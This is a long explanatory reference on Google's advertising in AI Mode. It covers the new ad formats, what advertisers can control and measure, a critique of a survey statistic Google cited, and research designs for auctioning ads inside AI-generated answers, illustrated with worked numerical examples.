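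Third, Google added checkout for retailers that support the Universal Commerce Protocol. PPC Land reported that a Direct Offer in the keynote demonstration had a button to buy with a one-time code. Pressing it applies the discount and completes the purchase through Google Pay. The shopper doesn't have to copy a code to the retailer's website, where they might change their mind or find the code has expired.

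Google said travel companies such as Booking and Expedia would soon be able to show special offers, including hotel rates, to people planning trips in AI Mode.

Google also made the offers easier to set up. Advertisers that use AI Max or Performance Max, Google's automated campaign tools, can create offers in their Google Ads accounts and cap the value of the offers to avoid overspending.

Drecksler reported that Direct Offers were also spreading from AI Mode to ordinary search results. Google advertises offers "within AI Mode and Search" at the top of its product page, but the only new placement it lists there is the AI Mode answer.

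### The survey Google cited

Google cited one statistic in support of its two AI Mode formats, that 75% of people report "making faster, more confident decisions" using AI Mode. The figure comes from an online survey of 13,189 adults in 25 countries that Google commissioned from the research company Ipsos in December 2025. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

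But according to the footnote to Google's post, the sample included only people who had bought something in the past week that took some thought and who already used AI Overviews, AI Mode or both for shopping. This excluded people who had tried these tools and given up on them. It also excluded people who researched a purchase that week but couldn't make up their minds, even though the finding was about confident decisions.

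Leaving out people who stopped using AI Mode could change the result substantially. Suppose 1,000 shoppers try it, and 600 keep using it while 400 stop. If 75% of those who stay and 10% of those who stop say it helped them decide faster and more confidently, that is 450 plus 40 people, or 49% of everyone who tried it. A larger survey of the people who stayed would still give 75%.

The claim mentions only AI Mode, but people who had used AI Overviews and never opened AI Mode could also qualify for the survey. Ipsos may have asked only AI Mode users the question, but then the 75% is based on fewer than 13,189 people, and Google didn't say how many. The result is also an average across countries that isn't weighted by population. Google gave no separate figure for the United States, the only country where it was testing the ads.

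The survey shows that many people who shop with Google's AI search believe it helps them. They may be right, but the survey did not measure how quickly they made decisions or whether they were happy with their purchases later. It also had no comparison group of people who shopped without AI.

The survey did not test the ads. Ipsos carried it out five months before Google announced the new formats, when ads in AI Mode were still a small American test. Nearly everyone who praised AI Mode must therefore have been praising a version without ads.

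Google nonetheless gave the figure as a reason for testing ads with product details and guidance. The figure could equally be a reason to leave AI Mode alone, since people were apparently deciding quickly and confidently without the ads. Google could test whether the ads help by showing the same answer to two randomly chosen groups, only one of which sees the ad, and comparing how long people took to choose and how many returned what they bought. Its post included no such comparison.

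## What advertisers supply, control and can measure

Google takes the ads in AI Mode from the Search, Shopping and Performance Max campaigns that businesses already run, and makes those campaigns eligible automatically. Businesses cannot buy AI Mode ads directly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* that Google kept this arrangement when it extended the ads to ten more countries in October 2026. Advertisers therefore influence their AI Mode ads through the material and settings of their ordinary campaigns.

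### Which campaigns are eligible

Each keyword in a Search campaign has one of three match types. Exact match covers searches that mean the same as the keyword, and phrase match covers searches that include that meaning. Broad match lets Google show the ad on related searches too, even if they share no words with the keyword.

Google at first required advertisers to use broad match or a campaign type that works without keywords, such as Shopping or Performance Max, to show ads inside AI Overviews. The same rule applied to AI Mode until September 2026, when Google began testing exact and phrase match there, as Adegbola (2026) reported in *Google tests traditional Search campaigns in AI Mode*.

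On 28 October, Google changed its help page to make exact and phrase match eligible when a search "expresses direct commercial intent". Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews & AI Mode* that Google later confirmed the change was live in both AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google gives two examples about swimming pools to show which searches qualify.

| Campaign | "pool vacuum cleaners" | "why is my pool green and how do I clean it" |
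|---|---|---|
| Search with exact or phrase match | Eligible | Not eligible |
| Search with broad match or AI Max | Eligible | Eligible |
| Shopping or Performance Max | Eligible | Eligible |

The second question names no product, but Google can match an ad to an answer that suggests vacuuming. Eligible ads still have to win the auction.

Google's product page *Ads in AI Mode* describes the formats announced in May as "powered by AI Max and Performance Max". A shop with only a standard Shopping campaign can appear in AI Mode, but it may not get an ad that Gemini has written for the user's question.

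Some industries are mostly absent. Google's help page on AI Overviews ruled out ads in categories such as gambling, healthcare and finance. AI Mode seems more open to finance, since *Google AI Mode ads* (Froggatt, 2026) lists the loan and credit card comparison sites LendingTree and NerdWallet among the most visible advertisers there in August. Froggatt works for Adthena, which tracks search advertising. Adthena found no ads for banking or legal services, and few on searches for a particular brand. In the second quarter of 2026, AI Mode showed ads on only 5.8% of the American queries Adthena tracked.

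### The product feed

A Shopping ad depends mainly on the retailer's product feed. In Search Engine Journal's *How To Advertise In Google AI Mode For Ecommerce* (2026), Tony Adam, who runs a marketing agency, compares the product title "Blue Shirt" with "Men's Blue Oxford Slim Fit Shirt, 100% Cotton". The longer title gives Google a fabric and a cut to match with a detailed question. Adam also wants descriptions to mention what a product is not right for. A retailer that pays per click saves money when the wrong customers don't click.

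In May, Google added optional attributes to Merchant Center, several of them meant mainly for conversational services such as AI Mode. One holds questions and answers about a product, and Google gives the example of "Does it have a headphone jack?" for a phone. Many shops already have such answers in their customer service records. Other attributes cover related products, variants, popularity and links to documents such as specification sheets. For AI-powered Shopping ads, Adam singles out material, fit and durability.

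Retailers can add all this without changing what shoppers see on existing listings. Google also advises them to keep prices, promotions, delivery terms and return policies up to date, and to supply a variety of images and videos. At many companies the advertising team doesn't manage the feed, so it has to persuade colleagues in merchandising or operations to do the work.

Adam argues that getting into the new formats depends less on bids than on the quality of the feed. The article includes no results from retailers that improved their feeds. When two shops both have good feeds, the bid matters as much as before.

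### Text, bids and budgets

Adam also writes that nobody writes ads for AI Mode. That fits the formats in which Gemini writes the text, but Adthena found that ordinary text ads there still use advertisers' own words. An advertiser supplies up to 15 short headlines per ad, and Google joins two or three each time it shows the ad. One advertiser's headline was "2026's Best Travel Cards – 2026's Top Credit Cards" when the question was about the best travel rewards card "for everyday use". When the question ended in "for travel" instead, the second half of the headline changed to "The Best Travel Credit Cards".

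Adthena collected 35,892 ads in AI Mode between 3 and 16 August 2026 and never saw an advertiser's complete headline repeated for a different question. A single ad with fifteen headlines can combine them into 210 ordered pairs and 2,730 ordered triples, or nearly 3,000 combinations. One advertiser had 976 ads in the sample, and choosing at random from 3,000 combinations would have produced many repeats. That advertiser was probably running many different ads, or Google was adding its own text.

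Adthena saw only the headlines Google chose, and half of them contained a number. If half of all the headlines advertisers supply also contain a number, Google has no preference for them. The data therefore doesn't support Froggatt's advice that advertisers supply headlines with numbers, prices or the current year because these are "earning their place".

Advertisers set a budget and a bid for the whole campaign and cannot bid separately for AI Mode. Many use Smart Bidding, in which Google's software sets the bid for each auction to meet a target, such as a cost per sale or a return on advertising spending. Adam says AI Mode requires Smart Bidding, but Google's help page on AI Overviews only recommends it.

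### What AI Max changes

AI Max combines three features for Search campaigns. The first widens matching beyond the advertiser's keywords, using broad match and the content of its ads and web pages. In an example from Practical Ecommerce, AI Max can show an ad from an advertiser that bids on "clear storage bins" when someone asks about the differences between clear and plastic storage bins.

The second feature, text customization, writes new headlines and descriptions from the advertiser's website and existing ads. The third, final URL expansion, picks the landing page. The person comparing bins might therefore see a headline about choosing a bin and land on a buying guide, though the advertiser chose neither for that search.

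On 30 April 2026 Google announced AI Max for Shopping campaigns, which turns feed data into ads for conversational questions. These ads can be text-only, even though they come from a Shopping campaign. Advertisers can switch off text customization and final URL expansion in Search campaigns, but Practical Ecommerce reported that Google had not said whether they could do so in Shopping campaigns.

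### One jacket, from feed to ad

Suppose a clothes shop sells a walking jacket for $120. The jacket's feed entry has the title "Women's Waterproof Walking Jacket, Packable, Blue", a photograph, the price and the number in stock. In the question-and-answer attribute, the shop has answered the question "Does it fit over a fleece?" with "Yes, with room to move."

The shop advertises the jacket through Performance Max and asks for $4 in sales for every $1 it spends, so it can afford $30 of advertising for each jacket sold. If Google's software predicts that 4% of clicks will lead to a sale, it can bid up to about $1.20 a click.

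Someone then tells AI Mode that they are going walking in Scotland in October with only hand luggage, and asks what to pack. Gemini's answer includes a waterproof jacket that folds up small. Google matches the shop's jacket to this answer using the words "waterproof" and "packable" in the feed. If the shop wins the auction, the person may see an ordinary Shopping ad for the jacket.

In a Conversational Discovery ad, Gemini could go further and write that the jacket fits over a fleece and suits a trip with hand luggage. The fleece claim comes straight from the feed, but Gemini would have to infer the luggage claim from "packable", since the shop never gave the jacket's folded size. Google promises "verified product details" in its AI Mode ads, but its product page doesn't explain how it verifies them.

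If the person clicks and buys, the shop sees one more click and a $120 sale in its Performance Max campaign. Google's reports don't show that the sale began with a question about packing for Scotland.

### Controls that carry over

The newest control is AI Brief, which Google announced along with AI Max for Shopping. Advertisers can give it three kinds of instruction, and Google's *AI Max Turns 1 with new ways to steer performance* gives an example of each. "Never mention prices" is a messaging guideline, "prioritize searches for healthy pantry staples" is a matching guideline, and an audience guideline might ask that ads for health-conscious people feature "clean products". Google planned to release AI Brief in English for Search campaigns first, then for Performance Max and AI Max for Shopping.

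Advertisers can preview sample ads and searches before they commit. These previews are less useful for AI Mode than for ordinary search because Gemini may write a new ad for a question nobody has asked before.

Other controls are more like on/off settings. Most of those in the table appear in Google's help page *About reporting in AI Max for Search campaigns*.

| Control | What the advertiser can do |
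|---|---|
| Brand lists | Include or exclude searches for particular brands |
| URL rules | Choose which of its pages Google may use, or exclude some |
| Negative keywords | Block searches that contain certain words |
| Asset removal | Delete headlines and descriptions that Google wrote |
| Text disclaimers | Make required legal text appear in every ad |

Advertisers mostly remove assets after the ads have run, because that is when the text appears in reports. Google also discourages heavy use of negative keywords. It asks advertisers to wait at least two weeks after switching on AI Max before adding any, so that its software can learn. Advertisers pay for any irrelevant clicks during that time.

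None of these controls keeps a campaign out of AI Mode. Until autumn 2026 an advertiser could stay out by running only Search campaigns with exact and phrase match, because those weren't eligible. The October change gave these advertisers access to AI Mode, so that no longer works. They can still keep their ads off exploratory questions, but to leave AI Mode completely they would have to stop the campaigns and lose their ordinary search ads too.

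Google also uses information that advertisers don't supply. According to Osmundson's *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (2026), Google changed its privacy policy in October so that a person's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive can influence the ads they see in AI Mode. Two people who ask the same question may therefore see different ads for reasons the advertiser can't determine.

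### What advertisers can see

Google adds clicks and sales from AI Mode to the campaign's other results. Froggatt and Adam both reported in August that Google had no separate report for AI Mode ads. Froggatt wrote that they fall under "Top ads", a category that also covers ads above ordinary search results. Rijo (2026) reported on 22 November, in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, that Google didn't break results down by conversational turn either. Advertisers therefore can't tell whether an ad appeared under the first answer or the fourth.

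Google shows advertisers which searches AI Max matched, which headlines and landing pages it used, and what the clicks cost and earned. These figures shouldn't be read as AI Mode results, because AI Max also places ads on ordinary results pages and AI Mode also shows ads from Shopping and Performance Max campaigns.

The list of searches has also become less reliable. In May 2026 Anthony Higman noticed a change in Google's documentation, which Search Engine Journal then covered in *Google Quietly Alters Search Terms Reporting For AI Queries In Google Ads*. For AI Mode and some other services, a reported search term may be Google's interpretation of what the person meant, not what they typed. In the jacket example, the shop might see "packable waterproof jacket" without learning that the person mentioned Scotland.

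A short paraphrase may be easier to use than a long conversation, and it protects the searcher's privacy. But retailers use the searcher's exact words to choose negative keywords, and companies in regulated industries check those words for compliance. Google has not explained how closely the paraphrases follow the original wording, or how negative keywords work with them. Very long questions may not appear at all, because Google hides searches that too few people make. Smarter Ecommerce's *Beyond blue links* predicted that many AI Mode questions would fall below that threshold.

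Google is testing one report that does cover AI Mode, called AI Performance Insights, with a limited group of American retailers. It shows how visible a retailer's products are in Google's AI services compared with competitors' products, and which attributes are missing from the retailer's feed. But it covers unpaid visibility, not ads. For the ads, Adam suggests watching for more searches for the retailer's brand, which is a weak substitute because a television campaign or a news story could also increase those searches.

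### Why pooled clicks are a problem

Suppose a retailer makes $25 on each sale before advertising costs. Its campaign brings 1,000 clicks at $1 each, which lead to 50 sales, so each sale costs $20 in advertising and the campaign makes a $250 profit. Suppose also that 200 of the clicks came from AI Mode, though the retailer can't see this. The table shows two ways the 50 sales could have come about.

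| | Clicks | Spending | Sales | Cost per sale | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** AI Mode | 200 | $200 | 20 | $10.00 | +$300 |
| **Case 1:** ordinary search | 800 | $800 | 30 | $26.67 | −$50 |
| **Case 2:** AI Mode | 200 | $200 | 2 | $100.00 | −$150 |
| **Case 2:** ordinary search | 800 | $800 | 48 | $16.67 | +$400 |

The retailer's report is identical in both cases. In the first, the ads on ordinary search lose money and the ads in AI Mode make up for it. In the second, the ads in AI Mode lose $150. A retailer that raised its budget because the campaign looked profitable might be buying more of the clicks that lose money.

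Google's Smart Bidding software could reduce the problem if it detects that clicks from AI Mode rarely lead to sales and lowers its bids for them. The retailer would have to trust that this was happening.

A separate AI Mode report would solve only part of the measurement problem. Someone who clicks on an ad for a jacket while planning a trip may buy it two weeks later after searching for the shop by name, and the shop may credit the sale to the later search. Counting only immediate sales would therefore understate the effect of AI Mode ads. But some people who click on an ad would have bought the jacket anyway, so crediting the ad with all of their purchases would overstate its effect.

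### What an experiment can recover

Advertisers can test AI Max by turning it on for part of a campaign's traffic and leaving it off for the rest. In August 2026, Google allowed these tests in campaigns with brand or location controls and announced another type of test that compares budgets and return targets across several campaigns (Ervin, 2026, *Make AI Max work for your business*).

The first kind of test can show whether AI Max pays for itself, but it can't isolate the effect of AI Mode. The group with AI Max also gets wider matching, new text and different landing pages on ordinary search. The group without it may still appear in AI Mode through broad match or, since October, through exact and phrase match on directly commercial searches. The budget test can show what the next $1,000 of spending brings in, but only for ordinary search and AI Mode together.

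A large retailer could also pause its campaigns in randomly chosen regions and compare total sales there with sales elsewhere. This would capture the delayed purchases and exclude purchases people would have made anyway, but it would measure only the combined effect of the campaigns. Only Google can measure the effect of AI Mode ads alone, because that requires withholding a retailer's ads from a random share of AI Mode answers while its other ads keep running.

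Practitioners have drawn modest conclusions. Froggatt calls the available indicators "directionally useful, forensically close to hopeless", though Adthena, which sells tracking of AI search ads, benefits from that view. Adam advises companies to treat AI Mode as preparation for where search is going rather than as something to adjust every week. *Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel* (Jarboe, 2026) recommends protecting existing budgets while testing whether ads shown to people early in their shopping pay off.

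### Google's figures for AI Max

Google's main performance claim is that advertisers who turn on AI Max in Search campaigns typically see 14% more conversions, or more value from them, at a similar cost or return. Conversions are the actions an advertiser wants, such as sales or enquiries. Google says the figure comes from its internal 2025 data for advertisers outside retail, so it doesn't cover the retailers that Shopping ads and Direct Offers are for.

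In an article for marketers in Europe, Google gives a higher figure of 27% more conversions, compared with campaigns that mostly use exact and phrase match. A bigger gain makes sense because those campaigns leave more searches for AI Max to add.

Even when the average sale has a "similar cost", the extra sales can cost much more. Suppose a campaign makes 100 sales at $20 each, for $2,000. With AI Max it makes 114 sales at $21 each, for $2,394. The average cost rises by only 5%, but the 14 extra sales cost $394, or about $28 each. A business that makes $25 on a sale before advertising would lose money on those extra sales.

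By April 2026 "hundreds of thousands" of advertisers were using AI Max, according to AdExchanger's *Google Touts Its AI Ad Tech Adoption And New AI Max Features*. Some may have switched it on because Google recommends it for AI Mode. The 14% figure is little help in deciding whether to do that, because so few ads ran in AI Mode in 2025 that nearly all of the gain must have come from elsewhere in Search.

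## How ads in a generated answer could be auctioned

An ordinary search auction sells ad slots that exist before anyone searches, but an AI Mode answer has no slots until Gemini writes it. Gemini also writes the ad in some formats, so Google may have to predict whether people will click on text that hasn't been written yet.

### What Google has disclosed

Google has said more about how ads in AI Mode are priced than about how they are selected. Soon after AI Mode opened in the United States, Dan Taylor said that its ads used the same pricing models as Google's other ads, according to Digiday's *How Google is adapting its traditional search ads for AI Mode*. He added that earlier questions in a conversation "can also inform the advertising experience".

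Google says it matches ads to both the question and the answer, but has said little more about how it selects them. An ad can appear inside an AI Overview only if Google also detects commercial intent and the ad wins the auction. In AI Mode, Google also considers follow-up questions when matching ads, according to Froggatt.

Google hasn't said whether relevance to the answer is a pass-or-fail test or part of Ad Rank. With a pass-or-fail test, an ad that barely passes can still win on a high bid. If relevance is part of Ad Rank, advertisers pay more per click for ads that fit the answer poorly. Google also hasn't said whether it picks the ad before or after Gemini writes the answer, whether the different formats compete in one auction, or how it predicts clicks on text that Gemini writes.

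Researchers have published several designs for auctioning ads in generated answers since 2023, and Google employees wrote or co-wrote many of them. None is known to be the system behind AI Mode, but they show how such an auction could work and which parts are difficult.

### Why ranking the ads is not enough

On an ordinary results page, a higher place is better for every ad, so Google can rank the ads and fill the places from the top. *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails in generated text, where the best place for an ad depends on the sentences around it.

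Suppose an answer about caring for a dog has room for one ad after the advice on food and another after the advice on vets. A pet shop that also runs clinics and a dog food brand each bid $1 a click, with these predicted click rates:

| | After the food advice | After the vet advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pet shop | 6% | 5% |
| Dog food brand | 5% | 1% |

The pet shop has the higher click rate in both places. If its ad goes in its better place, after the food advice, the two ads are worth 6 + 1 = 7 cents per answer. If the ads swap places, they are worth 5 + 5 = 10 cents. The auction therefore has to compare whole arrangements of ads, using a click prediction for every ad in every place.

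The ads also compete with each other for clicks. If people look at all the ads and pick the one they like best, Balseiro and colleagues can compute the best arrangement efficiently. If people read from the top and stop at the first ad they click, the problem is harder, and the researchers offer only approximate solutions. In one of these, a higher bid could bring an advertiser fewer clicks. Another method avoids this, but its guarantee weakens as the number of places grows. *A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2026) improves the guarantee to at least half of the best possible value.

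Researchers care whether higher bids bring more clicks because truthful auctions depend on it. An auction is truthful if an advertiser can do no better than bid what a click is worth to it. The simple search auction at the start of this reference isn't truthful. In that auction, advertiser A bid $2.00 and paid $1.80 a click. If a click is worth $2.00 to A, its 50 clicks bring a profit of $10. If A cut its bid to $1.50, it would drop to second place and pay only $0.80 a click. Even if it got only 30 clicks there, its profit would be $36.

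Advertisers in ordinary search can learn such tricks by changing their bids and watching the results, but they can't do this in AI Mode because Google doesn't report AI Mode results separately. With a truthful auction, they wouldn't have to guess how to bid.

### Selling influence over each word

In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues proposed an auction for every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at each step. Each advertiser supplies its own language model and a single bid. The auction averages the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by the bids, and draws a token from the result.

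Suppose an airline bids 2 and a resort bids 1, and the next word can only be "fly" or "stay". The airline's model gives "fly" a probability of 80%, and the resort's gives it 20%. The average probability of "fly", weighted by bid, is (2 × 80% + 1 × 20%)/3 = 60%.

The airline pays only when its bid changes the word. The software picks a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "fly" if the number is below 0.6 and "stay" otherwise. If the number is below 0.2, the word would have been "fly" even if the airline had bid nothing, so the airline pays nothing. It also pays nothing when the word is "stay". Between 0.2 and 0.6, it pays the lowest bid that would still have produced "fly". If the number is 0.5, the airline pays 1, half of what it bid.

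Dütting and colleagues set two conditions for the auction. An advertiser must pay more only when the text moves closer to what it wants, and a higher bid must not help it against some rivals while hurting it against others. They proved that any auction meeting both conditions is equivalent to one in which a higher bid always moves the probabilities toward the advertiser's own. The weighted average has this property, but a similar rule that averages the logarithms of the probabilities does not.

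They tried both rules on a version of Google's Bard model with two fictional companies, Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. With the weighted average, the text advertised both companies when the airline's share of the total bids was between 40% and 75%. Outside that range, it advertised only one. When the companies were direct competitors, Beta Resort and Gamma Hotel, the model sometimes mixed up their names and advertised a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel".

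The texts also contained made-up offers. The instructions mentioned no prices, but one ad offered a week at the resort for $1,000 and another offered 20% off all flights. In a real ad, the company would have to honour such an offer or disappoint the customer.

*Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) objects that advertisers have to express a preference for every token, which requires a lot of communication. The design also produces a joint ad rather than an answer to a question.

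Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Advertising*, extended the idea to answers. Advertisers report how much each possible next token is worth to them, and the auction uses each report to make a version of the unsponsored model that favors that advertiser. It then picks an advertiser at random, takes one token from that advertiser's version, and updates everyone's chances of winning the ad. The chances at the end of the answer decide who gets it. For example, if two advertisers start with equal chances and the next word is "packable", which has a probability of 30% in the first advertiser's version and 10% in the second's, the first advertiser's chance rises to 30/(30 + 10) = 75%.

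Liu and colleagues proved that an advertiser does best by reporting honestly at every point in the text. They scored the result by its value to advertisers minus a penalty for straying from the unsponsored answer, and proved that this score falls short of the best possible one by at most β ln *n*, where *n* is the number of advertisers and β is the strength of the penalty. With four advertisers, that is about 1.4β. In simulations based on real search queries, the design produced more revenue than auctions that chose the ad before or after the answer was written.

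But advertisers would be paying to change the answer itself, which would be hard to reconcile with Taylor's promise, reported by Digiday, to keep ads "separate from what we call organic content".

### Selling a share of the space

*Auctions with LLM Summaries* (2024), by Dubey, Feng and colleagues at Google Research, considers a paragraph that summarises several ads. Advertisers compete for prominence, which in the main example means a share of the words. The auction sets each ad's word limit, and a language model shortens the ad to fit.

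The auction scores each ad by multiplying its bid by its predicted click rate and applying a discount for lower places. It then raises each score to a power and divides the words among the ads in proportion to the results. The best power depends on how quickly extra words stop attracting extra clicks. If clicks grow with the square root of an ad's share of the words, the best power is 2.

In one test, three ads for golf lessons scored 0.645, 0.641 and 0.617. The second score was then discounted by 10% and the third by 19%. Dividing 60 words in proportion to the squares of the resulting scores gave the ads about 42%, 33% and 25%, or limits of 25, 20 and 15 words. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote summaries within a word of these limits. When the scores were 0.764, 0.710 and 0.113, the limits were 35, 25 and 0 words, so the third ad was left out.

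For each extra click, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have brought it. Suppose a $1 bid gets an ad enough words to draw 20 clicks per 1,000 showings, and a $2 bid gets it enough to draw 30. An advertiser bidding $2 pays $1 for each of the first 20 clicks and $2 for each of the other 10. The total is $40, or about $1.33 a click.

Dubey and colleagues proved that this makes truthful bidding optimal if a higher bid brings more prominence, more prominence brings more clicks on average, and the click predictions are right on average. The second condition depends on the language model as well as the auction. If Gemini shortened one company's ad badly, that company could pay for words that bring it no clicks.

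With the averaging in the third condition, the auction can use an estimate of how an ad with a given word limit performs on average, instead of predicting clicks on text that hasn't been written. Google could use the same approach for ads that Gemini writes.

The authors tested the auction on 1,000 invented queries, with ads written by Gemini and random bids and click rates. The auction produced more value for advertisers than giving every ad the same number of words, or showing full-length ads until the space ran out. This advantage shrank as the space grew, because full-length ads then fitted. But the test favoured the new auction, because the authors calculated clicks with a formula much like the one in their theory and chose its exponent to match.

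### Selling a place in each passage

*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) describes the design closest to an ad inside an AI Mode answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model looks up documents before it writes. Here it looks up ads. Before each segment of the answer, such as a sentence or paragraph, an auction picks an ad for the model to work into the text. *LERA* (2026) explains that picking the ad first keeps computation low, because the computation-heavy writing happens only once.

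The auction picks at random, with chances proportional to bid times relevance. Take three advertisers:

| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Second | $3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Third | $1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 18% |

If the second advertiser doubles its bid to $6, its score rises to 1.2 and the total to 2.8. Its chance becomes 1.2/2.8, or 43%. The first advertiser also has 43%, and the third has 14%. Doubling the bid raises the second advertiser's chance by a little over half.

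To make the draw, the auction multiplies each score by a random number and picks the highest result. For each click, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won with those random numbers. The paper's formula gives the second advertiser's average price. Suppose a click is worth $3 to that advertiser, people click its ad 2% of the times they see it, and the auction runs for 5,000 answers.

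| Second advertiser's bid | Chance | Clicks | Average price per click | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 20% | 20 | $0.93 | $41 |
| $3 | 27% | 27 | $1.34 | $45 |
| $6 | 43% | 43 | $2.45 | $24 |

In this auction, an advertiser that values a click at $3 does best by bidding $3, whatever the other advertisers bid. Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved this, assuming that an ad's relevance doesn't depend on the earlier segments of the answer.

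The random draw gives every advertiser some exposure, but it lowers the winning ad's average score to 0.89, compared with 1.2 if the first advertiser were always picked. The rule provably maximises a measure of welfare that falls to zero if any advertiser has no chance of winning. This is fair to advertisers, but users may see irrelevant ads.

In the main experiment, four invented companies competed for places in a three-sentence answer about which books resemble *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Each auction ran 500 times. The quality score, from 0 to 1, measured how similar the text was to an answer without ads. Holding one auction per sentence, with repeat winners allowed, earned 0.371 on the paper's revenue scale and scored 0.700 for quality. A single auction that placed three ads across the whole answer earned 0.238, which is 36% less, and scored slightly higher for quality, at 0.715.

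In the sample texts, one ad per sentence meant the model had to fit a maker of computer processors into its first book recommendation, so it compared the novel's social issues to those the company's customers deal with. When the model could place the ads anywhere, it recommended two books first and mentioned the processors in the last sentence.

### Making ads compete with the answer

The segment auction forces an ad into every segment. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) adds the option of showing no ad. Its auction assigns a value to the unsponsored text and admits an ad only if the ad's bid times its relevance is at least that value.

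Suppose the unsponsored text is worth 0.5 in the three-advertiser example. The first advertiser then has to bid at least 0.5/0.6 = $0.83, the second $2.50 and the third $1.25. The third advertiser bid only $1, so it drops out. The minimum is highest for the second advertiser because its ad is the least relevant. Google's minimum scores are similarly stricter for low-quality ads. The unsponsored text stays in the draw with the remaining ads, so a segment can end up with no ad. Han and Dai proved that truthful bidding is still the best strategy.

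They compared their auctions with the segment auctions on a question about visiting Hawaii, running each auction 100 times. They reported revenue per ad, and multiplying that by the number of ads gives a rough total revenue for each answer.

| Auction | Ads per answer | Revenue per ad | Rough total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ad per sentence, repeats allowed: original | 3.00 | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| One ad per sentence, repeats allowed: Han and Dai | 2.15 | 1.64 | 3.53 |
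| One ad per sentence, no repeats: original | 3.00 | 1.06 | 3.18 |
| One ad per sentence, no repeats: Han and Dai | 1.67 | 1.63 | 2.72 |
| Whole answer at once: original | 3.00 | 0.88 | 2.64 |
| Whole answer at once: Han and Dai | 2.00 | 1.07 | 2.14 |

Han and Dai conclude that making money from ads "need not compromise output quality". Their method earns more revenue per ad in all three comparisons, but its rough total revenue is higher in only one. In the other two, the platform earns about 14% and 19% less because it shows fewer ads.

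The platform also sets the value of the unsponsored text. At the value Han and Dai chose, only an airline and a holiday rental company passed the test for the first sentence. Halving it would have let a skincare company pass too. An outsider who knew only the auction's rules therefore couldn't tell how well it protects the answer, because that depends on the value the platform sets.

### Revenue, quality and separation

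All these designs measure quality by predicted clicks or by how close an answer is to the one without ads. Neither measures whether the user got good advice. An answer could closely resemble the one without ads and still replace the best product with an advertiser's.

Other researchers propose keeping ads separate from the writing of the answer. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), advertisers bid on broad genres, and the platform estimates how well each ad would fit each slot in the response. *PILA* (2026) argues that asking one model to serve both the user and the advertisers may make it worse at serving the user. Separation suits the ads Google shows below an AI Mode answer, but it is harder to apply to a Highlighted Answer because that ad sits in the list of recommendations.

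Advertising could also affect the quality of a platform's answers. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) models a platform that spends less on quality when ad revenue is higher, because it earns more by reaching as many people as possible. In one example, the platform cuts quality to zero once each ad earns more than a certain amount. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) assumes instead that better answers make ads more valuable by revealing more about what people want to buy.

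Both effects could occur in AI Mode, where a more detailed answer gives Google more products to match with ads but may also settle what the person buys.

### When the conversation continues

A follow-up question can change which ad fits best. If it raises the second advertiser's relevance from 0.2 to 0.6, that advertiser's chance of winning the segment auction rises from 27% to 53% with the same bid. The platform may therefore gain by waiting to show an ad.

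*Ads in Conversations* (Banchio, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) studies how long a platform should wait before showing an ad in a conversation. In its model, two advertisers bid before the conversation starts, and the platform shows one ad. As the person talks, the platform learns whether they would click on each ad.

Suppose two advertisers each bid $2 a click, and each ad has a 50% chance of suiting the person. In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the other bidder. If the platform runs the auction at once, the price is $2 and the person clicks half the time, so the platform earns $1 on average. If it waits until it knows which ads suit the person, it earns $2 in the quarter of conversations where both do. In half of conversations only one ad suits the person, and its advertiser pays nothing because it has no competition. The platform's average falls to $0.50.

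Waiting would be better for the user, who would see a suitable ad 75% of the time instead of 50%. But waiting would halve the platform's revenue, so the platform shows the ad early.

In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the platform does better by waiting for a good match. Advertisers expect this and bid less, because they may face no competitor. Banchio and colleagues proved that without a minimum price, the second-price auction earns more than the first-price auction. The ratio of their revenues is one divided by the chance that an ad suits the person, so the second-price auction earns twice as much when that chance is 50% and ten times as much when it is 10%.

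A minimum price can reverse the result. With a minimum of $1.50 in the example, an advertiser without competition pays $1.50 instead of nothing. If both bids stay at $2, waiting earns (25% × $2) + (50% × $1.50) = $1.25, more than the $1 from showing the ad at once. Banchio and colleagues found that with the best minimum price, the first-price auction earns as much as possible, while the second-price auction can still end too early and bidding one's true value is no longer always the best strategy.

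Google's ordinary auction resembles a second-price auction with minimum scores, so the model suggests that those minimums could affect when ads appear in a conversation. With three advertisers, the platform may wait to show an ad even without a minimum price, because losing one still leaves two competing. The basic model leaves out the risk that the person ends the conversation before an ad appears.

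Microsoft has tested a related approach with real users of its Copilot assistant. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes a system that first decides, at each turn, whether an ad is likely to harm the user's experience, and only then chooses ads. In a 20-day experiment, the system raised "revenue per mille" (revenue per thousand) by 22% and ad coverage by 74%. If that means revenue per thousand responses, and coverage is the share of responses with ads, each response with ads earned about 30% less than before. If it means revenue per thousand ads shown, total revenue may have roughly doubled. Neither figure measures how users felt about seeing more ads.

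## June to November 2026: product carousels, follow-up ads and new countries

It is hard to say when the formats from Google Marketing Live first reached users, because Google labels all ads in AI Mode "Sponsored" without naming the format, and most of what outsiders know comes from screenshots that search specialists post of their own searches. These screenshots show that an ad unit exists, but not how often it runs.

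### Possible sightings of the May formats

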